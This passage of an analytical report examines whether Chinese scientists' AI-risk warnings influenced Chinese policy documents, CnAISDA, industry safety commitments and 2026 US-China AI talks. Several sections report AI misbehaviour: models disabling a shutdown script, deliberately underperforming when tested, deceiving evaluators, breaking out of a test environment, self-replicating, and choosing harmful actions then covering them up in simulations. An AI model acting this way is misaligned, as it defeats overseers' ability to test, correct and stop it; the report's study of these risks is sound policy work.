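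The four scientists' request was very different from a warning about AI, however. They asked Deng to spend money on science, which pleased researchers and ministries and took money only from others competing for the budget. They also appealed to competition with the United States, an argument that works against a Chinese scientist who wants AI development to slow down. The closest parallel in the IDAIS statements is the demand to fund safety research. A leader could agree to that without restraining any company, and could even present safety research as another field in which China should lead.

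### The gene-edited babies

A better comparison for a case of restraint comes from biology. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to protect them from HIV. Within a day, 122 Chinese scientists published a joint statement calling the experiment crazy and demanding strict oversight and legislation. The government suspended his work that week, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

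Legal change took longer. The Civil Code of May 2020 required research on human genes and embryos to respect the law and ethics. An amendment to the criminal law in December 2020 made implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. The leadership had already approved a national committee on science and technology ethics in 2019.

Officials would probably have acted even if Chinese scientists had not protested, because the case embarrassed China abroad. But the scientists immediately told the government that the experiment had no serious defenders in their field and that a stricter law was the right response. They also showed that Chinese researchers can publicly demand limits on their own science without getting into trouble.

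Several things made the ban on gene-edited babies easy. China already had rules against editing embryos for reproduction, though with weak penalties, so legislators were strengthening an accepted norm. One identifiable culprit was involved, and no large Chinese industry depended on the practice. AI, by contrast, is central to the government's economic plans, many companies are developing it, and experts disagree about what would count as crossing a line. Banning gene-edited babies also gives a country's rivals very little advantage, whereas Chinese leaders would expect a limit on frontier AI to help the United States unless the Americans accepted it too.

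The main difference is that legislators acted after the babies had been born, while Yao and Zeng are asking them to act before a disaster. Singer and colleagues think a major AI incident could quickly turn official attention from innovation to risk. If that happened, officials could use the signatories' existing proposals. But an accident doesn't always lead to debate in China, as the censorship after the self-driving car crashes showed. And legislators might have time to pass a law after a serious cyberattack, but not after a permanent loss of control.

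## Have the scientists' warnings entered Chinese policy documents?

Several dangers the scientists warn about now appear in Chinese policy documents. The clearest example is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guide from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. Its 2024 version covers AI that copies itself and seeks power, and the 2026 version adds AI that deceives its testers or improves itself. It is much less clear that the scientists put those ideas there. The best-known phrase in the official texts, about keeping AI under human control, dates from 2021, a year and a half before any of the scientists signed an international statement.

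### How to tell influence from coincidence

An official text can resemble a scientists' statement because the drafters listened to the scientists, or because both groups had read the same things. Influence is plausible if the text meets four conditions:

1. It contains a specific idea found in the scientists' statements.
2. It came out after them.
3. Somebody who signed had access to the people who wrote it.
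4. No other explanation accounts for the resemblance as well.

Almost everyone who writes about AI wants it to be safe, so a call for safety in a policy document is too general to suggest that the scientists' warnings influenced it. A proposal to register models above some threshold of computing power is better evidence. The hardest part is usually showing that the idea came from the scientists, because Chinese officials also read foreign laws, American companies' safety reports and their own earlier documents.

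Even "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*) is by itself a weak match for the scientists' warnings. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term as applied to AI in Chinese writing. In ordinary Chinese it can mean that a machine stops following rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to manage it. The term would cover a self-driving car that skids off the road.

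The test is more likely to understate the scientists' influence than to overstate it. A professor's private advice to a minister leaves no public record, so a document can fail the test even if one of the signatories influenced it.

### The phrase about human control is from 2021

In September 2021 the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, chaired by Xue Lan, issued ethical norms for AI. They included the clause 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan calls this the first hint that specific concerns about frontier AI were entering Chinese policy. He adds that the norms were soft law from a single ministry and did not necessarily represent the views of the Party's leaders.

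Xue chaired the committee and Zeng Yi was a member, so they could hardly have had better access. But the norms were written before there were any international statements, so they cannot show that such statements influenced Chinese policy.

Officials and scientists may have drawn on the same source. Human oversight was already a standard principle in AI ethics, and the European Commission's expert group had listed it first among its requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019. The Chinese clause also follows a list of rights to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction and stop a system at any time, so it looks at least as much like consumer protection as a precaution against superintelligence.

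Alternatively, the clause may have come from people who later signed the international statements. Xue could have helped to get the idea into a ministry's document in 2021 and then signed international texts with similar content. If so, the scientists' influence came earlier, through a committee, and a search for the effects of the 2023 statements would miss it. Nobody has published the committee's drafts, so we cannot tell who proposed the clause.

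The same Chinese words reappeared in October 2023 in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping introduced. As Sheehan points out, the top leadership had now endorsed a principle from one ministry's committee. The foreign ministry published the Initiative on 20 October, eleven days before the Oxford statement came out, so the statement cannot have inspired it. Copying from the 2021 norms is enough to explain the wording.

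Chinese diplomats had also talked about control before then. On 18 July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in a speech MIRI quotes that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people should be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng gave his warning about extinction at the same meeting. Zhang must have prepared his remarks before hearing Zeng's, and a stop button is close to the right to halt a system in the 2021 norms.

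The scientists could still have helped get an existing phrase promoted. Sheehan suggests something like this when he writes that the Party and government began making clearer and stronger statements while many elite scientists were warning of the risks. The timing fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with a reaction to ChatGPT, which alarmed scientists and officials at the same time when it arrived in late 2022.

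### Bletchley and a seat at the table

In November 2023 the vice science minister Wu Zhaohui, a former AI researcher, represented China at the Bletchley Park summit. China and 28 other parties signed a declaration there that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentioned unintended problems of control. These ideas are specific enough to match the scientists' warnings, but the Oxford statement came out only the day before the summit, and China was accepting language from a drafting process led by the British hosts.

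Sheehan offers a more sceptical explanation for the signature. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had repeatedly expressed concern that other countries would shut China out of international rule-making. Signing allowed China to remain part of that process whether or not its leaders shared the fears in the text. In Sheehan's account, it was unclear just after the summit whether China was genuinely concerned or only manoeuvring, but by August 2024 he saw mounting evidence that it did share the concern about extreme risks.

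The sceptical reading is the better one for the Bletchley Declaration, since China had an obvious reason to sign that had nothing to do with Yao or Zeng. It also fits the Global AI Governance Initiative, which presented China's principles to other countries. It is much less convincing for Chinese leaders' instructions to their own bureaucracy.

### What did the Third Plenum mean by AI safety?

The Party issued an instruction of that kind in July 2024, after the Third Plenum, a meeting held about every five years to set economic and social policy. The decision included the words 建立人工智能安全监管制度. The Party's official English translation is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates them more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system".

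*Anquan* can mean safety or security, so the clause could refer to almost any hazard. Sheehan interpreted it by looking at where the Party's leaders had placed it. The clause is in a section on national security, in a part about public safety that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and monitoring for biological hazards. A different section covers content produced by generative AI. He concluded that the leaders were referring to large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial accidents or epidemics, and not to censorship.

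Later, an official Party explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but no frontier risks. A commentary in the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, was closer to the scientists' concerns, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and for general-purpose large models that people can control.

The clause came four months after the IDAIS scientists had asked in Beijing for national regulation, and one month after Xi's letter to Yao. But it contains nothing distinctive. Chinese ministries had been regulating algorithms since 2021, and leaders listing hazards to supervise would probably have included AI without the scientists' advice. Sheehan claimed only that concern about AI safety "appears to be gaining some traction" in top policy circles. He also quotes a saying popular with Chinese policy advisers, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to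 security", which shows how easily the same word can be used to argue for faster development.

### TC260's first version and the Beijing red lines

Two months later, TC260, the internet regulator's standards committee, published a much more detailed list of dangers in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). The framework comes closer than any earlier official text to passing the test.

TC260 described a risk that AI might become uncontrollable in the future. Such a system could acquire outside resources by itself, replicate itself (自我复制), become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. Elsewhere in the document, the committee warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and could help attackers by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.

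TC260's list covers many of the same risks as the red lines the scientists had drawn in Beijing six months earlier: replication, power seeking, weapons and cyberattacks. It doesn't include AI that deceives its designers or AI that improves itself. TC260 also proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold. The IDAIS scientists had asked for almost the same thing in March, and neither gave a figure for the threshold.

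Each item has other good explanations, though. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 described tests of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, so TC260's drafters could have found both ideas there. In October 2023 the US government had required companies to report on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the European Union was adopting its own threshold. The Cyberspace Administration had been running a register of algorithms since 2022.

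Self-awareness stands out in TC260's list because it is not among the Beijing red lines. It resembles a concern in the 2021 paper by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and their colleagues, who worried about a machine's uncontrollable "consciousness". Huang signed the Beijing statement, so a signatory's older Chinese work may again have mattered more than the international text. But one shared word is weak evidence, and the idea is also common in science fiction.

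The scientists presented their red lines to senior officials in Beijing, but the organisers did not say whether any of these officials came from the internet regulator. In the framework's opening lines, TC260 presented it as a way to implement the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative rather than as a response to the scientists' warnings.

TC260 also did very little to address the danger it had described. It classed uncontrollable AI under "ethical risks", together with discrimination and disruption of the social order. The technical remedies for that category are filtering prejudice out of training data and requiring emergency controls on AI in important sectors, neither of which would do much against a system trying to seize control.

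### The 2025 action plan and version 2.0

On 26 July 2025 the foreign ministry published China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan renewed the call for a widely recognised "safety governance framework" (安全治理框架). Scientists at the fourth IDAIS meeting, which had ended in Shanghai the day before, called for verifiable red lines and an international body to coordinate them. Their statement came too late to change the plan's text, and the plan's phrase resembles the title of TC260's framework more closely than anything the scientists wrote.

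TC260 published version 2.0 that September. Version 2.0 kept the earlier warning about replication and a struggle for control, and added that AI's intelligence could make a sudden, unexpected leap. Self-improvement could cause such a leap, but version 2.0 was less direct about this than its successor.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the new version went further on catastrophic risks in general. A new appendix on trustworthy AI put loss of control at the top of its list of principles and required that humans "retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, TC260 suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control". The term "loss of control" proves little by itself, however, because the drafters also used it for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

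The idea of a circuit breaker, though specific, need not have come from the scientists' statements. The Oxford signatories had demanded the ability to shut down any system that crossed a red line, but the 2021 norms already included the right to stop an AI system, and the Chinese ambassador had asked for a stop button three months before Oxford.

Version 2.0 also contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from models that anyone can download, including the risk that criminals could more easily train malicious models. TC260 proposed only to strengthen the assessment of flaws that spread from such models, which falls far short of the Oxford demand to register open-source copies.

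The internet regulator guided the drafting, and China's national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT) organised it. Lin (2025) reported in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that research organisations and leading companies took part. The acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei, neither of which had staff among the signatories of the first four IDAIS statements. The acknowledgements also include universities and research laboratories, so a signatory's colleagues may well have contributed. Only the drafting records would show which of them wrote about loss of control.

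Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explainer that version 2.0 had brought AI's possible existential risks into policy considerations, and he considered the extreme risks one of its most important additions. In China Daily, an expert named Hong, probably the same person, described the document more diplomatically as a way of "further aligning with international norms". If the drafters were mainly copying foreign practice, China's scientists would have been one of many channels through which it reached them.

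Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was written mainly for a domestic audience, which makes it more likely to reflect what Chinese officials think. TC260 released it during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, and took a different AI initiative to the UN General Assembly a week later. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Some evidence suggests that the document was written for foreigners, since the official English translation came out alongside the Chinese and several passages call for international cooperation.

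That conclusion seems right, and it weakens the idea that China only wants a seat in global governance, but it does not show that the scientists were the cause. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* said that academics were still debating AI governance intensely, but that many of their discussions seemed to have had limited effect on policymaking. It also said that the internet regulator had become cautious about new binding laws, and that updating the framework every year was a way to stay influential without them.

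### What Xi told the 2026 World AI Conference

At the opening of the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, Xi urged measures to "forestall loss of control". He also called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". MIRI treats the speech as a sign that China wants to coordinate with other countries.

The last of Xi's phrases is the one from 2021, and the emergency systems are not new either. Xi had asked for monitoring, warning and response at the Politburo session in April 2025, and the State Council repeated the request in its guidelines for spreading AI through the economy (Chen and Gu, 2026, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*). The explicit warning about loss of control was new for Xi. It followed three years of statements by Yao, Zeng and their colleagues, but also three years of rapid progress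 in AI.

The conference's official conclusions had a different emphasis. Beijing Review's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) opens by describing the challenges of AI as questions of "technology ethics, data security and regulatory frameworks". China, as chair, called for a balance between "development and security" ("security" is presumably *anquan* again). The chair singled out two problems for urgent action: the uneven distribution of resources and the unfair distribution of power between countries. The numbered points begin with innovation and the spread of AI through industries and households.

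None of this resembles the IDAIS statements. Representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations attended, and many governments care more about getting access to AI than about losing control of it. A host that wanted their support would naturally write about sharing AI's benefits.

### Deception and self-improvement in version 3.0

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. It is the first of the three versions to describe deception of testers and recursive self-improvement in plain terms, and it now includes most of the scientists' main concerns.

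On deception, the committee wrote that models pursuing a goal might take system permissions without authorisation, get around safeguards, and even 主动欺骗评测人员、隐藏真实能力, "actively deceive evaluators and conceal their real abilities". This is very close to the Beijing red line on misleading designers and regulators. In a separate box, TC260 gave examples:

- Some models had disabled a shutdown script so that they could go on working.
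- Some had noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse.
- In at least one case a model had broken out of its test environment and into a real external system to improve its score.

TC260 attributed these examples to industry reports (业界相关报道), so the drafters could have learned about deception directly from the companies and research groups that found it in models, as the scientists had. Someone like Yao may have persuaded the drafters to take the reports seriously, but nothing in the document indicates this.

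In the preface, TC260 warns that AI is already showing signs of accelerating its own development through "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升), and that people should be alert to the possibility of the technology's speed and direction exceeding human prediction and control. This concern may come from the Beijing red line, but the wording is closer to a slide about AI exceeding human forecasts and control that Zheng Nanning showed in 2025, three months after he lectured the Politburo. The warning may therefore reflect a scientist's influence, though Zheng is not a known signatory of the IDAIS statements.

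Version 3.0 also has a principle on preventing loss of control that version 1.0 lacked. The principle's call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response follows Xi's July speech almost phrase by phrase and ends with the same clause about human control. TC260's drafters could have taken this wording from the speech without drawing on a scientists' statement.

TC260 comes closest to the scientists' aims where it wants China to actively study 灾难性风险的共识性准则, "consensus guidelines" for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The IDAIS signatories had been requesting an agreement on catastrophic risks since 2023, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines had demanded one by the end of 2026. TC260 also added threats to human survival and development to the risks that call for timely action. In 2024 the equivalent passage covered only national security, the public interest and individual rights.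 It is plausible that the scientists influenced the text, but the drafters had official precedents for both "catastrophic" and "consensus", since China had accepted the first word at Bletchley and Xi had just called for a consensus-based framework.

The IDAIS forecast in London about unskilled cyberattackers at most made an existing concern at TC260 more urgent. The committee had already warned in 2024 that AI was making cyberattacks easier to launch. Five months after the London forecast, it wrote that attackers could now launch complex operations by giving instructions in everyday language.

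新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the organisations that worked on version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the internet regulator's data and technology centre. Research institutes and companies also took part. The announcement doesn't name individual authors.

央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reported that staff of both organisations explained the framework on state television. Wang Zhiwei of the data centre wanted better routine testing for contaminated training data, hidden flaws in open-source components and weak safeguards. Li Yangchun of the academy described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. This resembles the outside audits the Venice signatories had proposed, but regulators also supervise many ordinary products this way. In the quoted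 remarks, neither official mentions self-improvement or catastrophe. Television producers choose what to broadcast, but the selection suggests that extreme risks were not the main message for the public.

They are not the document's main message either. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), and devotes much of the text to data, agents, robots and supply chains. It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng emphasised the new material on agents, and said that regulators may use the framework as a benchmark although it is not mandatory.

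Across the nine texts, the official wording has moved steadily closer to the scientists', but the public record does not rule out another source for any of them. The scientists' warnings are most likely to have influenced versions 1.0 and 3.0 of the framework.

| Text | Idea that matches the scientists' | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms, September 2021 | AI always under human control | Predates the statements; common in AI ethics by 2019 |
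| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | The same clause | Copied from the 2021 norms; predates the Oxford statement |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Catastrophic harm; problems of control | British-led drafting; China wanted a seat at the table |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | An oversight system for AI safety | Ministries already regulated AI; *anquan* is ambiguous |
| TC260 framework 1.0, September 2024 | Self-replication; power seeking; registration above a threshold | OpenAI's tests; American and European rules; China's algorithm register |
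| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | A widely recognised safety framework | General diplomatic language; TC260's own title |
| TC260 framework 2.0, September 2025 | Emergency shutdown; a leap in intelligence | The 2021 right to stop a system; alignment with foreign norms |
| World AI Conference chair's statement, July 2026 | Only a general balance of development and security | An appeal to developing countries |
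| TC260 framework 3.0, September 2026 | Deceiving evaluators; self-improvement; guidelines on catastrophic risks | Industry reports; Zheng Nanning's warning; Xi's July speech |

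## Have the warnings changed what Chinese institutions, companies and diplomats do?

The signatories' clearest practical achievement is CnAISDA, the network that several of them launched in 2025 to represent China in talks on AI safety. Many leading Chinese AI companies have promised to test their models, but nobody can enforce these promises. In 2026 China and the United States opened official talks on AI and agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, an arrangement that researchers at Fu Ying's centre had recommended. No Chinese developer seems to have slowed down or withheld a model because of the scientists' warnings.

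### How the signatories built CnAISDA

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Singer and colleagues found that the announcements encouraged some of China's leading AI thinkers to seek an institute of their own. The first public sign came in June 2024, when several Chinese panellists at BAAI's conference in Beijing welcomed the idea in reply to Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. The same month, Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network".

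Several groups then competed for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared claiming to belong to a Chinese safety institute. In a speech at the UN in September 2024, Zeng showed a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". That is a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name, so the plan was probably well advanced five months before the launch.

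The network launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Xue Lan's institute and Andrew Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event. Xue introduced the network and Yao gave the keynote, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Because the network included the rival institutions, the government didn't have to choose among them.

CnAISDA has eight founding members. Three are academic: Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng works. Three more are state-backed laboratories: BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The other two, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), belong to the industry ministry.

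By July 2025, people from at least seven of the eight had signed an IDAIS statement. The likely exception is CCID, which had done little work on AI. CCID coordinates more than twenty bodies, including the semiconductor industry's association, and Singer and colleagues suggest it might be there to represent development interests.

In its founding text, CnAISDA took up several of the IDAIS scientists' proposals. It called on scientists and governments to agree on risks and red lines, and to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. It also wanted the international community to know about the most advanced AI systems and be able to curb the "proliferation and operation of dangerous models". A year earlier, the IDAIS signatories in Beijing had given almost the same reason for registering models. Yao and Xue had signed that statement and their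 institutes hosted CnAISDA's launch, so in this case it is easy to see how an IDAIS statement influenced a Chinese institution's text.

The Chinese version of the founding text calls for early warning (预警) of dangerous systems but does not mention thresholds. This makes it weaker on that point, because a general call for early warning does not oblige anyone to set the level of ability at which a developer has to stop and check.

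In mid-2025 CnAISDA did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, its website was only in English, and it did not test models. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues concluded that its main function was to represent China abroad, and that the government probably supported it mostly to secure a place in international discussions.

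CnAISDA became more visible at home that July, when it organised a three-hour plenary session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI reported that this was the conference's first main session to focus on safety. One speaker was Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency. He said several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government", which no official had publicly confirmed until then.

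CnAISDA does not seem to have announced any testing programme of its own since. It may also have trouble finding American partners, because the US government has put BAAI on a trade blacklist.

### Who does the testing?

CnAISDA members CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have all run safety evaluations of AI models. Some test for answers that China considers harmful to its national image, and others test for catastrophic risks, such as advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of the work is sometimes unclear.

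Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is not one of the eight founding members. It acts as a kind of AI safety institute for the city of Beijing and appears to run safety tests on Chinese models. Developers do not seem to need its approval before releasing a model.

Yao's institutes have tested for some of the dangers he warns about. Xu Wei, a vice dean at Yao's institute in Tsinghua, and his colleagues ran 14,400 simulations with 12 leading language models to study how AI agents make decisions in crises such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose harmful actions without malicious prompting and then tried to cover them up. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous. The simulations were artificial, but the study shows that people around Yao are spending time and money on the problem as well as signing statements about it.

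### What have Chinese companies promised?

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish frameworks with concrete risk thresholds, and to take safety measures when a model reached a threshold. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025, but Zhipu does not seem to have published one in time. Two other Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed around the time of the Paris summit.

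Many more companies signed a Chinese set of commitments. On 24 December 2024, 17 firms endorsed a list drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT. They promised to:

- give resources to dedicated safety teams;
- test their models rigorously, including by attacking them to find faults;
- protect their data;
- secure the software and hardware that their models run on;
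- be more transparent and allow outside oversight;
- do research on frontier AI safety, particularly for agents and robots.

The 17 companies included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, none of which is known to employ an IDAIS signatory. The companies' managers may have found it harder to refuse a request from an alliance guided by the industry ministry than an invitation from a group of scientists.

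Concordia AI called the commitments the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had taken. But the commitments emphasise thresholds less than the Seoul commitments do, so a company can meet them all without deciding in advance what would make it stop. CAICT asked the companies to report by March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used for testing. It gave them OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as examples, so American companies' practice probably shaped the commitments at least as much as the scientists' statements did.

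CAICT and the alliance published a revised version at CnAISDA's session in July 2025, by which time 22 companies had signed. The revision added promises to join international safety discussions and to assess more carefully how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. It dropped the mention of agents and robots and did not define the "frontier" risks that companies should prevent. CAICT also published summaries of 43 common practices, but they are too general to show what any particular company does.

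This makes it hard to tell whether the promises changed anything. A company that already had a security team and tested its chatbot for banned content could probably have signed without doing much more.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe AI risks, the most detailed Chinese attempt to turn red lines into tests. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. It includes most of the dangers in the 2024 Beijing statement, though it has no separate category for power-seeking by AI.

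For each danger, the framework has a red line and an earlier "yellow line". A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where developers can release it with ordinary monitoring. If the model is between the two lines, they should strengthen its safeguards and control its release, and if it is beyond the red line, they should suspend development or deployment. The yellow line serves much the same purpose as the early-warning threshold that the IDAIS signatories had proposed in Venice.

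The laboratory then tested 18 leading models. The first edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reported that none had crossed a red line, and none had reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most had reached the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models had reached it for self-replication and deception. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone.

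Those results are less reassuring now than they were in 2025, especially on cyberattacks, where models have become much more capable. The framework also depends on developers choosing to use it. The laboratory can publicly report that another company's model is in the red zone, but it cannot stop that company from releasing the model.

### Does any Chinese rule require tests for catastrophic risk?

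China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires developers to carry out safety or security assessments, but these focus mainly on politically sensitive content. TC260's frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, but they are voluntary. In March 2025 the national legislature's standing committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI, which made a comprehensive AI law look distant. Chinese companies therefore appear to have no specific legal duty to check, before releasing a model, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

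Leading developers have begun to talk more about safety testing. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Fu's centre says that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Zhipu's Tang Jie have both stressed it in recent public remarks on AGI. But it is hard to tell from such remarks what either company tests for, or what result would lead it to withhold a model.

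American organisations ran two of the most worrying published tests of Chinese models in 2026, the replication tests of Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Outsiders can run such tests because anyone can download the models, but by then it is too late for the developer to withhold them.

### The official talks of 2026

China had for some time been sending more senior officials to speak about AI risk abroad. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's seven most senior leaders, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked international competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a probable danger that people neglect. The next month China sent a vice premier to the AI summit in Paris, where it had sent only a vice minister to the earlier one at Bletchley Park. But it still had no official talks on AI with the United States.

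Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing in mid-May 2026 to restart such talks. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says the Chinese announcement did not specify any topics. But Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, saying that the two countries would set up a protocol to "make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".

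The first session took place in September during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the visit's results on 26 September: the two countries would establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next round in November, and create a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

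The American announcement was almost identical, except that it called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name is misleading to readers of the scientists' statements, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions, and neither mentions a limit on AI that surpasses people.

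The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi as urging safeguards at the White House and Trump as resisting curbs. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Before the two met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This would be close to what the IDAIS scientists have recommended since 2023, but it would be a modest step because neither country would have to use the shared methods.

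The incident channel was also unfinished. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. These details matter because a company whose agent has escaped onto the internet may not want to tell its own government, let alone a foreign one, and without clear rules officials have to decide under pressure whether to use the channel.

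After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This goes beyond the two countries' 2024 agreement on human control over nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives only Bessent's account, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

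### Did the signatories have a part in the talks?

No signatory is publicly known to have taken part in the official talks. The AI passages of the September announcements name no scientists, and the talks began in negotiations run by trade officials.

But the signatories' institutes had worked on the idea of an incident channel well before the governments adopted it. In July 2025 Xue's institute and Fu's centre helped host a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Their partners included Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and two groups at Oxford. On 12 May 2026, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, Xiao published a proposal for several narrow forms of cooperation, including communication about AI incidents.

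China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) reported more proposals from Fu's centre on 24 September. Sun Chenghao wanted the two governments to name responsible departments and specify which incidents required notification. His colleague Zhou Bo suggested a mechanism for AI crises with clear conditions for making contact. The governments announced their channel two days later, too soon for the article to have had much effect, though Sun and Zhou may have had some idea of what the negotiators were discussing.

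The workshop and Xiao's article are better evidence, because they came early enough to have had an effect and Fu presumably still has contacts among China's diplomats. But officials could have thought of an incident channel on their own. Nuclear powers have used hotlines for decades, and the two governments were already working on crisis communications between their armed forces.

The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had also recently raised high-level concern in both the US and China, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This could explain why Bessent spoke of non-state actors in May, just after the IDAIS scientists' London statement on the same group.

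Xiao criticised the preparation for the talks in early September, writing that Beijing had not published a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape much of the discussion. She also described an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and safety groups know most about the risks but only governments can act on them. According to her, experts at IDAIS and other unofficial meetings were already discussing many of the technical questions, and the main obstacles were political. If China's leaders had adopted the scientists' programme, they could easily have used it as their agenda.

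### What did the foreign ministry mean by "fear-mongering"?

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman said they agreed. Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. He wanted countries to promote open and inclusive AI development instead (People's Daily's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)).

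The Chinese government was evidently not treating all talk of extreme risk as fear-mongering, though the remark, taken alone, sounds like a rejection of everything Yao and Zeng have said. On the day of the remark, TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework, which warns of catastrophic risk. Ten days later, Xi asked at the White House for AI to stay under human control.

Guo was more likely objecting to the limits on chip sales to China that came with Amodei's proposal. Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Chinese state media had made a similar complaint, accusing the American government of mixing up AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

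Still, Guo gave no sign that Beijing was interested in a slower pace for everyone, which the ministry could have welcomed while rejecting the chip controls. Yao, who had signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, would presumably have liked that answer.

### Why development comes first

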